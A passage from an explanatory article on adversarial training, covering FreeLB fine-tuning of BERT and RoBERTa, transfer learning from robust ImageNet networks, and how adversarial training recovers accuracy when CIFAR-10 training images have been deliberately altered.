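| GLUE, overall | BERT-base | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| GLUE, overall | RoBERTa-large | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| ARC-Easy | RoBERTa-large | 84.13% | 84.81% |
| ARC-Challenge | RoBERTa-large | 64.44% | 65.36% |
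| CommonsenseQA | RoBERTa-large | 72.1% | 72.2% |

The gains tend to be larger on tasks with little training data, as one would expect if the perturbations reduce overfitting. CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, has 8,500 training examples, and RoBERTa's median score on its development data rose from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, the score rose only from 90.2 to 90.6. But BERT's score fell on MRPC, which has just 3,700 examples.

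These perturbations have no direct counterpart in the text a reader sees. Slightly changing the embedding of "river" produces a list of numbers that generally isn't the embedding of any word. Zhu and colleagues call their attack strictly stronger than one that changes the text, but that holds only if the replacement word's embedding lies within the budget, and a small budget may rule out most substitutions.

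The fixed vocabulary may also explain why accuracy doesn't suffer. If the perturbation budget is less than half the distance between the two closest word embeddings, a model can in principle recover every original word after an attack, so it can be robust and still use all the information in the text. This holds for every possible sentence because the vocabulary is finite, whereas measured distances between photographs cover only the images in a dataset. Under the explanation based on fragile patterns, accuracy need not fall in such a case, and reduced overfitting can explain the gain.

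FreeLB made the models more stable. On CoLA, a 2,000-step attack on the embeddings typically raised the loss by 0.00014 after FreeLB, compared with 0.00061 after standard fine-tuning. These figures are not comparable with robustness to pixel changes of 8/255, and they don't measure resistance to attacks that rewrite the sentence.

### Moving a robust network to a new task

A network that loses accuracy on its own dataset may still be a better starting point for another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted standard and robust ImageNet networks to 12 other datasets. They either trained only a new linear classifier on the network's fixed features or fine-tuned the whole network. For each dataset, they used the best architecture and, for robust networks, the best ℓ2 training budget.

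| New dataset | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With fixed features, robust networks had higher average accuracy on each of the 12 datasets, though some differences were tiny. With fine-tuning, their accuracy was higher or about equal. Choosing among several training budgets gave the robust networks a slight advantage, but that could not explain the results on CIFAR.

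Adversarial training still lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself by as much as usual. In one comparison of two networks with the same architecture, the robust network scored 56.78% on ImageNet and the standard one scored 73.66%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, however, the robust network scored 97.27% on that dataset and the standard one scored 96.08%. Salman and colleagues propose that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer independently. Among networks with the same training budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did transfer better.

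These results fit the idea that standard networks gain accuracy on ImageNet from fragile patterns that are less useful elsewhere. They are hard to explain if adversarial training simply teaches worse features.

The very large gains on CIFAR may simply be due to the low resolution of its images. Salman and colleagues enlarged them from 32 × 32 to ImageNet size, but the enlarged images lack the fine detail that a standard network has learned to use. The best training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets. When the researchers shrank the other datasets' images to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, the budget had a similar effect across datasets.

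Fine-tuning on unaltered images can also remove robustness, so higher accuracy on the new task doesn't mean the network is robust. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) describes transferring robust ImageNet networks to CIFAR without adversarially perturbing the CIFAR images. These networks were considerably more accurate on clean images than networks trained adversarially on CIFAR, but less robust.

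### When someone has altered the training images

Adversarial training also helps when someone has made slight changes to the training images to spoil whatever learns from them. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, tested six altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which every label was still correct. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each version and measured accuracy on the ordinary test set:

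| Training method | Original training images | Six altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.62% | 9.40–61.35% |
| Random noise | 94.26% | 10.52–63.36% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 85.18% | 82.84–86.74% |

Adversarial training did about as well on the altered images as on the originals. It still had its usual loss, scoring about 8 to 12 points below standard training on untouched data. It did better than standard training on the altered images only because standard training failed on them.

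The reason is simple if the alterations are no larger than the training budget. Each original image then lies within the budget of its altered copy, so a network that is right everywhere around the copy is also right about the original. Writing D for the original distribution and D̂ for the altered one, Tao and colleagues proved that, for any classifier f,

$$\text{clean error of } f \text{ on } D \;\le\; \text{robust error of } f \text{ on } \hat{D}$$

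The guarantee is useful only if the robust error is low. At 8/255 it usually isn't, and the measured accuracies are much higher than the bound guarantees. These networks were trained at the usual budget, so they are probably robust too, but the accuracies above are for unattacked images.

The explanation based on fragile patterns predicts this recovery most directly. If standard networks rely on patterns that small changes can reverse, then small changes to the training set can mislead them, and a network that ignores such patterns is less vulnerable. An explanation based only on the amount of data does not easily account for the recovery, because both methods used the same number of images.

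Another experiment by Tao and colleagues shows that ignoring a pattern can both hurt and help. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict which of two classes the picture belonged to. A standard VGG-16 network scored 99.9%, but only 49.1%, no better than guessing, when the digits no longer matched the classes, because it had ignored the photographs. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.3 across the whole picture, but their network still relied on the digits, which remain readable under perturbations of that size.

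Tao and colleagues instead let the attacker change the digit half of each picture in any way, but not the photograph. Their network learned to use the photographs, and it scored 91.3% on the ordinary pictures and 91.2% on those with mismatched digits. Ignoring the digits lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on the ordinary pictures and raised it by 42.1 points on the mismatched ones.
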